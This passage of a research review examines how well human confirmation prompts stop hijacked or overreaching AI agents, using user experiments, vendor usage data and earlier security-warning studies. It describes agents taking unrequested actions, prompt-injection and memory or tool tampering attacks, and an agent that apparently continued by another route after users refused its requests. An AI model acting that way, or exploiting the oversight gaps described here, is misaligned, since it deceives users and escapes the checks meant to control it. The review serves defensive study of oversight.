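Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, "never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run without a prompt. The remaining 199 produced confirmation prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Coverage was 81%, but people refused only 33% of the prompts. If this group had refused prompts as often as the first group did, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group blocked. The rules themselves did little damage, and most of the extra overreach got through because people approved it when asked.

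The approval rate was high partly because of who saw the prompts. People who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and would then see no prompt about it, which left more permissive people to answer. If we count every "never" as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, 60% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group. The difference in who answered therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

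The rest has no clear explanation. People who have just written a set of rules may feel they have dealt with the risk and read later prompts less carefully. Yan did not test this, however, and the three designs differed in several ways. All three groups reported feeling in control, so users' sense of safety would not have revealed the difference.

People also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about eight hypothetical actions. In the rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts matched an action that the same person had ruled out, and people approved 24 of them. Users' stated limits were a poor guide to what they would approve, though some people may have reconsidered sensibly once they saw the details.

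Private information was the only category in which "never" would have blocked all overreach without interfering with required work, because both actions in it were overreach. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because people couldn't have known that no useful action would need their private data. Those who chose it then approved 32 of the 46 requests.

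Yan assigned each tool's category by hand in the experiment, but a real product would need software to do this. In a separate test, where a model sorted tools by their descriptions, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. None of the descriptions was deliberately misleading, so a tool with a deceptive description might get past the rule more often.

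The comparison between the groups is weaker because not everyone was assigned at random. The study software at first assigned people to the three conditions randomly, but Yan later recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group for that condition alone. Without those 19 people, the result is similar, with the rules group blocking 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the group that saw every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2).

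The random part of the sample is odd too, because its three groups contain 34, 44 and only 16 people. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 500 studies. More people may have quit the version with rules. If so, those who stayed may have differed from the other groups, perhaps by being more inclined to say yes.

### Why these people refused more than Anthropic's testers

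The first group refused overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, although the commands were presumably far more harmful than a lounge pass. One likely reason is the wording, since people can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" without training but need it to understand many shell commands. Yan's descriptions were also accurate, whereas a hijacked agent may explain its actions inaccurately.

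The gap may also reflect how often something was wrong, as in the earlier comparison with the 80 volunteers. Overreach made up 39% of the first group's prompts. The group refused 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.8. Raising the threshold for refusal by 1.3 standard deviations, less than the average shift in the visual search experiments, would lower the refusal rate for overreach to 13.6%. The rarity of overreach could therefore be enough to explain this gap too.

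The short session probably helped too. People finished the study, including the questionnaires, in about 11 minutes, so they had little time to get tired or form a habit. Yan also told them that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to finish.

The opening questions may also have put people on guard. Five of the eight described an assistant doing something its user had not asked for, such as posting a public update or looking through financial accounts. Six of the seven overreach actions closely resembled one of those examples. The exception was the call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved, but it was also the most obviously helpful of the seven, and that may be why they approved it. Still, ordinary users don't see examples of likely problems just before their agent starts work.

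All of these differences would make 59.6% an overestimate for daily use. The artificial setting could bias the figure in either direction, because the bank account and messages were imaginary and people had nothing to lose by approving or to gain from the assistant's help.

Yan's experiment also had no attacker. The assistant overreached by taking extra actions, which people could compare with the day's tasks. The experiment does not measure how often people would notice an expected action with one altered detail, such as the neighbour's false address in the inbox example.

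### Overseeing Operator on manipulative websites

For an earlier experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites designed to mislead both the agent and the user. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Dark patterns manipulate through layout and wording and require no injected instructions.

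Twenty-two people each completed eight of sixteen tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They did not know the study was about manipulation. For the oversight tasks, they watched recordings of Operator. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The researchers recorded whether each person avoided the manipulation. This measure is closest to a refusal rate, although people could object at any moment, not only when a confirmation prompt appeared.

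Averaged over the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. They did better with Operator on ten sites and worse on two. On the remaining four, nobody fell for the manipulation in either condition. (Tang and colleagues put the number of improvements at 14, which appears to include these four ties.)

| Manipulation | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
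|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Unnecessary account registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The table shows how often people avoided five of the manipulations. In a separate test without human overseers, Operator paused for confirmation on these five and avoided the other 11 by itself. On the 11 sites, people overseeing Operator avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on average, but much of that success was due to the agent. On the five sites where Operator had paused, the average was 54%. That was better than the 33% people managed alone on the same sites, but the manipulation still succeeded nearly half the time.

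Only about a dozen people saw each site in each condition, and the recordings may not have exactly matched Operator's behavior in the separate test. The experiment also had no condition with Operator's confirmation requests turned off, so it can't show how much of the improvement from 72% to 85% came from human oversight.

When people did stop Operator, they often had not recognised the trick. Some ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Such caution could stop an injected action, but it would also stop some useful work.

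Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people looked at. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative on 66% of tasks with Operator and 59% without it. Several looked only at the product Operator had picked. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A confirmation prompt that shows only the chosen action has the same limitation, because the user may need to see the other options to know that something is wrong.

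### Noticing defects in finished work

When an attack gives Ruth nothing to approve, as with the fake invoice, she has to notice the problem in the agent's finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of checking with 36 people and a coding agent. The researchers planted the defects themselves, so the study doesn't measure hijacking or refusals.

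Each person used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests missed. One silent defect made a billing program ignore refunds. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

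In 65 of the 71 cases, people made at least one check beyond the required tests, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. Some people ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases their checks produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

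A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task just before it had failed tests, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people saw the second sequence, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. If the effect is real, refusing an obvious attack in the morning might do little to protect Ruth from a subtle one in the afternoon.

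People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and ordinary users rarely get such feedback.

People also miss errors when they rely on the agent's account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Users who trust a confirmation prompt written by the agent could make the same mistake about an action that has not yet happened.

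### Live injections with prompts on and off

No published trial appears to have exposed a working agent to real injections while randomly assigning people to use it with or without confirmation prompts. This would be the most direct test, because comparing how many attacks succeeded in each group would account for the hijack rate, coverage and refusals together.

The closest experiment is *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people used agents that were under attack. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Five of the nine attacks were indirect prompt injections, and the rest tampered with the agent's memory or tools. In tests beforehand, the attacks worked on GPT-4o 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant should have encountered them.

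The experiment compared three warnings. One group saw a single notice at the start, another saw a reminder beside every reply, and a third got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. People answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8.6% of cases with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert.

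These figures measure whether people noticed an attack, and a person who noticed one might still have let it succeed. An "unsure" answer could also have been a guess. People had to acknowledge the alert but were not asked to approve or refuse a specific action. Every group received a warning, so the experiment can't show how much any of the three warnings helped compared with no warning.

The size of the groups is also unclear. The text describes three random groups of about 100 people, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit the numbers in the tables if each person's three tasks are counted separately. If the groups were that unequal, the researchers may not have assigned people as the text describes, and the comparison between warnings would be less reliable.

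Alerts seem to have helped more when people could easily check the problem. In the web search task, 50% of people given the alert noticed something wrong, compared with 9.8% of those given the opening notice. In the email task, where the agent leaked information and deleted the evidence, the figures were 15% and 9.3%. Confirmation prompts may also help less when users can't easily verify what the agent is about to do.

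Other studies have compared attacks with and without a safeguard, but without human participants. Hossain and colleagues tested two small models in 120 attack runs each. The models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 runs when the software approved everything, and in 6 and 7 when an automatic monitor blocked suspicious actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) replayed AgentDojo's attacks through approval requests, which language models and fixed rules answered. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated human approval, but they acknowledge that their test with a real model did not include an approval layer.

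A full trial would need many participants because good agents now resist most attacks. Suppose each participant's agent faces one attack, 1% of attacks succeed without confirmation prompts, and prompts cut that to 0.5%. The trial would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use far fewer people if the agent always attempted the attacker's action and they randomised only whether a confirmation prompt appeared. They would learn how many attacks the prompts stop, but would need another test to measure how often attacks hijack the agent.

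## Usage records, surveys and interviews from deployed agents

Anthropic and OpenAI can see how users answer confirmation prompts during real work, when the users' own files are at stake. But nobody has labeled which of those prompts were for harmful actions, so the records give an approval rate for all prompts, not *d*, the refusal rate for harmful ones. Nearly all of the records also come from coding agents, so they provide little evidence about people like Ruth who give an agent access to their mailbox.

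### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If the company calculated both figures the same way, the share of prompts that users refused more than halved in five months. Newer models may have proposed fewer actions that users disliked, or users may have become less attentive.

Many users may well approve prompts by reflex, but such a high approval rate is weak evidence that they do. Anthropic argues that the rate suggests this, while accepting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 10 of 10,000 prompts were for dangerous actions and users refused 300 prompts in total, the approval rate would be 97% whether they refused all 10 dangerous actions or none of them.

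| Users | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate | Refusal rate (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every danger | 10 of 10 | 290 of 9,990 | 97% | 100% |
| Catch one | 1 of 10 | 299 of 9,990 | 97% | 10% |
| Catch none | 0 of 10 | 300 of 9,990 | 97% | 0% |

The approval rate is the same in every row because harmful actions are so rare. The approval rate would limit *d* only if harmful actions outnumbered refusals. For example, if 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful, 300 refusals could stop at most 30% of them.

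A reviewer can approve nearly every request and still be good at spotting dangerous ones. OpenAI's Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and needs approval only when an action would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of a second model to answer these requests in place of its staff. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval, and the second model approved 713 of them (99%). In a separate test with synthetic cases, it denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions. It probably approved so many requests in daily use because few of them warranted refusal.

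If the model judged all 720 requests correctly, only about 1% of them warranted refusal. In the earlier signal detection example, that same low proportion lowered the refusal rate to 10%.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more than single commands, which is plausible, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from mid-2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described planning as a negotiation in which they questioned the agent's design and refined it over several rounds, so many of the rejected plans may have been first drafts.

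Five of the 17 also relied on the plan afterwards to know what the agent had done. If the agent read an injected instruction after the user approved the plan, the plan would not include that instruction.

### Allow rules and sessions without prompts

Users themselves can also reduce coverage, *g*, by writing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

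Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so a rule that allows all commands beginning with "python" also allows a one-line program that uploads a folder to a stranger. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these percentages are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about half of active users had given up most of the protection that shell prompts offer. Otherwise, about a quarter had.

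Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users also allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. These users work at a company that builds agents, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to be the main reason. Trębacz and colleagues blame the interruptions from confirmation prompts, which frustrate users and often make long background tasks impossible.

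A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. If attacks were spread evenly across sessions, at most 75% of them could trigger a prompt. If all of those did, and people refused at the 13.6% rate from the planted-command experiment, prompts would stop about 10% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Broad allow rules would lower that further. However, attacks are unlikely to be spread evenly. Some people turn prompts off only inside an isolated environment, where a successful attack can do less damage.

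These figures are from before August, when automatic review became the default for most new sessions. Under automatic review, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules until the user switches to another mode.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Practice seems to make people more permissive, although people who use an agent that much may have been more permissive from the start.

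### Interrupting the agent instead

The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each action and instead intervening when something goes wrong.

Independent records also show that users often correct their agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns. Based on a model's classification of their messages, they told the agent that its work was wrong or had failed after about 46% of turns. The developers in the sample were early adopters working on public code, and they may be more demanding than most users.

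These corrections seem to mainly concern the quality of the work. The Decoder lists the most common reasons for interrupting as supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%) and the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). To prevent harm, an interruption also has to come before the harmful action finishes. The median turn in Baumann and colleagues' data lasted about 20 seconds. Ruth's agent could easily send the allotment plan in that time, and complaining afterwards would not undo it.

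### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval and automatic review. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and, separately, from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

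Harmful actions rated 7 or above for severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions under automatic review. The rate was also lower under automatic review at every other severity level Anthropic tested. These figures count harmful actions that were carried out, so they depend on both how often the agent attempted such actions and how often a safeguard stopped them. Anthropic does not separate actions caused by attacks from those in which the agent overstepped on its own.

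The biggest problem is that users chose their own mode. Someone who works on a live database has good reason to approve each action manually, as Anthropic recommends. Manually approved sessions could therefore contain more serious damage even if manual approval were safer. The two groups of users may also have differed in experience or in the models they used.

Counting only flagged sessions could mislead too. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At the percentages above, 63 sessions would be harmful under manual approval and 72 under automatic review. Automatic review would then have less than half the rate of harm among flagged sessions but a slightly higher rate overall. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outside readers cannot rule this out.

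The grading could have favoured either side. If the model treated a click on "Yes" as an explicit request, it would have missed some harm that users approved by mistake. Some harm in the manual group may also have come from commands that an allow rule let through without a prompt, which would reflect a gap in prompt coverage rather than user inattention.

Measuring how much harm confirmation prompts prevent would require a third group with neither prompts nor automatic review. Every session in this comparison had some form of review, so even randomising it would not be enough.

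### Reviewers who grow more lenient

Unlike the published figures on permission prompts, public records of code review track the same people over time. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent can propose a set of changes, called a pull request, which a person reviews before the changes are added to the project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten.

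The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% approved less often. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

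In January, approval rates in the same projects were 30.7% for agents' pull requests and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for agents was 10 percentage points higher than the rate for people, so reviewers had not just become more lenient toward everyone.

Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of code quality. All four main agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and less to comment on. The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time and found that experience mattered more, but the two are hard to separate because each person's later reviews also come later in the year. The rise was also clearly distinguishable from chance only for GitHub Copilot.

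These rates are a poor guide to *d* because approving a pull request differs from approving an action. The reviewer of a pull request sees finished work, can run tests on it and can return to it the next day. A confirmation prompt interrupts the user partway through a task, and the user must decide on an action that has not happened yet. The action's effects, such as a leaked password, may never show up in the code.

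Pull request reviewers can leave a comment without approving or rejecting, and they did this in more than half of these reviews. A low approval rate therefore does not mean a high refusal rate either. Reviewers asked for changes in 11.2% of their earliest reviews and 5.6% of their latest.

### How developers say they decide

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how they reviewed the agent's code and approved its actions. 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

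The habit was least common for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most common for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). The higher rate is worrying because prompt injections often arrive through those connections and stolen data often leaves through them.

Of the 147 developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who had not. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely, and the difference remained. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to skip close review for four types of action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands.

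Approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues do not count it as a mistake. They discarded about two-thirds of their 583 submissions, mostly because the respondents had finished implausibly fast.

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they read permission prompts. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

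About 77% of participants said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Such checks would help Ruth more against the forwarded document than against the neighbour's false address, which looks like part of the task.

Time pressure can override these habits. One of the 18 people Salerno and colleagues interviewed admitted that they read nothing when work was due in three hours. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

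A third interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with the earlier refusals. The new route may have been harmless. But if an attacker is directing the agent, a refusal may not prevent the harm because the agent can try again, and *d* would then overstate the protection.

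### Stated and recorded habits

How much attention people report paying depends heavily on the question. In one survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

The 97% approval rate is consistent with both figures, since careful people also approve harmless actions. The planted-command experiment is a better check, and it suggests that people overestimate how carefully they read prompts. If nearly half of users read each prompt carefully, more than 13.6% of the testers should have refused a clearly dangerous command. The comparison is rough because the testers were different people and had nothing of their own at risk.

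Users also appear less strict in practice than they say they are. About 59% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 62% said the same of sensitive data. But Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, but the survey also found that users who require approval don't necessarily read the request.

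Accounts of live supervision are harder to compare with the logs. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary. In the logs, interruptions occur in only 4.5% to 9% of turns, but those could be all the turns that needed one. However, the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and most looked at the agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to. They relied on checking the result, which is often enough to catch a bug but happens too late to prevent the theft of a file.

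Surveys and usage records both suggest that users become less careful over time. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents noticed this in themselves, and Claude Code's records show that experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often. None of these surveys matched respondents' answers to their logs, so they can't show whether the people who said they read every prompt were the ones who refused harmful prompts.

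## Earlier studies of security warnings and app permissions

Web browsers and phones have long asked people to make security decisions, and studies of how people respond seem to disagree. A 2012 study found that only about one in six Android users looked at an app's permissions before installing it. A 2013 study found that most people obeyed their browser's warnings about dangerous websites. None of these studies involved an AI agent. They measured how people respond to warnings, so they are relevant to the refusal rate but not to the hijack rate or coverage.

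### Browser warnings in ordinary use

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what Firefox and Chrome users did after more than 25 million warnings. Both browsers warned about malware (harmful software) and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) when a site was on a Google list of known dangers. They showed a certificate warning when they could not verify a site's identity. This can mean someone is intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just set up the site badly. The table shows how often users continued to the site.

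| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the share of people who turned back, between 77% and 93%, is close to a true refusal rate. The certificate figures can't be read this way, because nobody knows how many of those warnings concerned real attacks, and someone who continued to a badly configured site may have made the right choice.

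The high refusal rates don't show that people are good at recognising danger, because when every warning is correct, a person who obeys them all without reading is right every time. The browser had already identified the site as dangerous and advised people to leave, whereas a confirmation prompt usually leaves the user to judge whether the action is safe.

### Warnings in the laboratory

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested the same attack on people who got a warning and people who did not. A similar trial is still missing for agents. Sixty people bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own cards, believing the study was about shopping. They then received fake emails in the shops' names, with links to fake login pages.

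Without a warning, all nine people who followed a link entered their login details. Firefox's warning covered the page until the user made a choice, and none of the 20 people who saw it entered their details. Internet Explorer had a similar warning, but 9 of 19 people ignored it. Internet Explorer also had a small pop-up that offered no choice and vanished if the user was typing when it appeared. Nine of the ten people in the pop-up group entered their details, so it was hardly better than no warning. The groups were small, and people were grouped by the browser they already used, not at random.

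Internet Explorer's full-page warning looked much like its certificate warning, which may be why it did worse than Firefox's. Half of the Internet Explorer users said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox users, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it.

In laboratory studies, certificate warnings often failed to stop people from continuing to a website. Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) tested the warnings on 100 people in *Crying Wolf*. According to Akhawe and Felt's review, 90% continued to their bank's website in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% did so in Firefox 3, which had a redesigned warning. The figures were only 5 to 10 percentage points higher for a university library's site, although much less was at stake.

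Akhawe and Felt suspect that people seem more careless in laboratory studies than they really are. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 46% of participants said they had continued past the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 36% of people who logged in with their own bank details ignored the warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were using made-up passwords.

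This strengthens the main objection to Anthropic's planted-command experiment, that testers had nothing of their own to lose. If 46% of those testers approved the command only because of the experimental setting, the refusal rate on their own machines would have been about 60% instead of 13.6%. That estimate is probably too high, since people also want to finish their tasks when they use their own machines.

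### Android permission lists

In 2011, just before users installed an app, Android listed everything the app would be able to do, such as read their contacts. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others choose and install an app on their own phones.

About 17% of survey respondents said they looked at the permissions, and about the same share of people did so in observed installations. Another 42% of the people observed did not know the permissions list existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. When the researchers asked the people they had observed whether one of their own apps could send text messages without their knowledge, 36% answered correctly, about what guessing would produce.

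The study did not measure how often people refuse a harmful app. Participants installed popular apps for finding coupons, and ignoring the permissions list may have done them no harm. But someone who never looks at the list can't refuse a harmful app because of it. In the survey, 57% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of those interviewed could describe a case in detail.

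About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but didn't look at it said they used to read it.

### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus. A noticeably new stimulus can restore the response, which distinguishes habituation from tiredness. Habituation can begin almost at once. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

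In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the effect for longer, scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days as they looked at pictures of warnings. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention recovered only partly overnight. The participants only rated how serious each warning seemed, so they had nothing to refuse.

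The same researchers then ran a field experiment in which 102 students installed and reviewed three apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks. The students saw about five permission prompts a day. About 37% of the prompts listed a permission they had been told never to accept, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on these permissions and could lose course credit for accepting too many. Even so, among students whose prompts always looked the same, the refusal rate for these dangerous requests fell from 87% to 55%.

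The students may have learned to ignore the rule because the apps were safe, so nothing bad happened when they accepted a dangerous permission. Two explanations that fit other experiments don't fit this one well. Dangerous prompts stayed common throughout, so the students were not learning that such prompts were rare, and five prompts a day is too few to tire anyone.

The students' refusals declined about as steeply as those of Anthropic's testers. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional prompt lowered the odds of refusal (refusals divided by approvals) by about 2.7%, or 74% over 50 prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's sessions also lowered the odds by 74%. The close match is partly luck, since Anthropic's testers saw their prompts in one sitting and the students saw theirs over weeks. The two experiments differed more in their starting points. The students,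 who knew exactly what to refuse, began with a refusal rate of 87%, compared with about 17% for Anthropic's testers.

Habituation also makes people miss changes in a prompt's text. In a 2013 experiment described in Vance and colleagues' review, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed online workers the same dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a second experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. An attacker whose request follows a run of harmless ones would benefit from the same effect.

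### Changing the design or adding a step

In the field experiment, 47 of the 102 students saw prompts whose appearance kept changing, sometimes with animation. Their refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%, about a third of the drop in the other group. It is unknown whether the benefit would last beyond three weeks. The review also describes an older experiment in which moving the buttons to random positions made people less likely to ignore a message in risky situations.

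Extra clicks seem to achieve less. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning, and its designers expected the second to be a strong deterrent. Firefox required only one, yet a smaller share of its users continued. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared existing browsers and did not vary the number of clicks themselves.

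Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*, looked into why Chrome users ignored certificate warnings so much more often than Firefox users. Slides by Felt give the share who continued as 68% with Chrome's own warning, 56% when Chrome displayed Firefox's design, and 33% in Firefox itself. On these figures, the design explains about a third of the gap. (The slide also has "47%?" beside the middle figure, which would raise that to 60%.)

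Much of the remaining difference between the Firefox and Chrome rates may come from how often each browser repeated its warnings. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. In an example from Akhawe and Felt, a person who turns back from one site and continues to another nine times would continue past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. An "always allow" rule changes the approval rate for an agent's prompts in the same way.

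Where a prompt puts its details also matters. Chrome named the certificate error in the main text of its warning, and the share of users who continued ranged from 57% to 82% depending on the error. Firefox named the error in a later dialog, where it had little effect on whether users continued. Chrome users opened links to more information for only 1.6% of certificate warnings. If Ruth has to click to see the address her agent is sending the allotment plan to, she will probably never see it.

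### Why some warnings worked

People were three times as likely to continue past a certificate warning as past a malware warning. The rarity of malware warnings probably explains only part of this gap, because they were just modestly less frequent. Akhawe and Felt counted an average of 2.8 malware warnings or 3.7 certificate warnings over about a month per Chrome installation that showed that type of warning at all.

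Among certificate warnings, people were less careful with the more common ones. The most common error made up 56% of the warnings, and people continued past it 82% of the time, often in under two seconds. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people continued past those warnings 57% of the time and took longer to do so. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also say an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

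The pattern fits better with how often each kind of warning is right. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, many certificate warnings were false alarms, and Android showed its permission lists for nearly every app. The threshold shift described earlier would produce this pattern. Users' beliefs also matter, even when the warning is correct. The share of Chrome users who continued past malware warnings ranged from 11% to 25%, depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt think it rose when a well-known site accidentally loaded a malicious advertisement, because users trusted the site more than the warning. In the 2008 phishing experiment, all but three of the people who ignored a warning said they had not trusted the warning.

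But a warning can lose its effect even if it is always right. The students knew that every listed permission was forbidden, and their refusals still fell by a third.

Interrupting people appears to be necessary, as the failure of Internet Explorer's pop-up shows, but it isn't enough. Most people continued past Chrome's certificate warning even though it filled the whole page.

None of these studies isolated the effect of having a safe alternative. Easy alternatives did not prevent the decline in the field experiment, where students could choose from ten apps each day. In the phishing experiment, about a third of those who obeyed the warning did so believing that the shop would cancel their order. But they were buying things like paper clips for a study, and might have hesitated more to obey if they had wanted the items.

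### How far this applies to agents

Most confirmation prompts resemble certificate warnings and permission lists more than malware warnings. They interrupt the user, but they usually describe an action without judging it, and most of the actions are harmless. Refusing also delays work that the user asked for. The refusal rates of 77% to 93% for malware and phishing warnings are therefore a poor predictor of how often users will refuse an agent's prompts.

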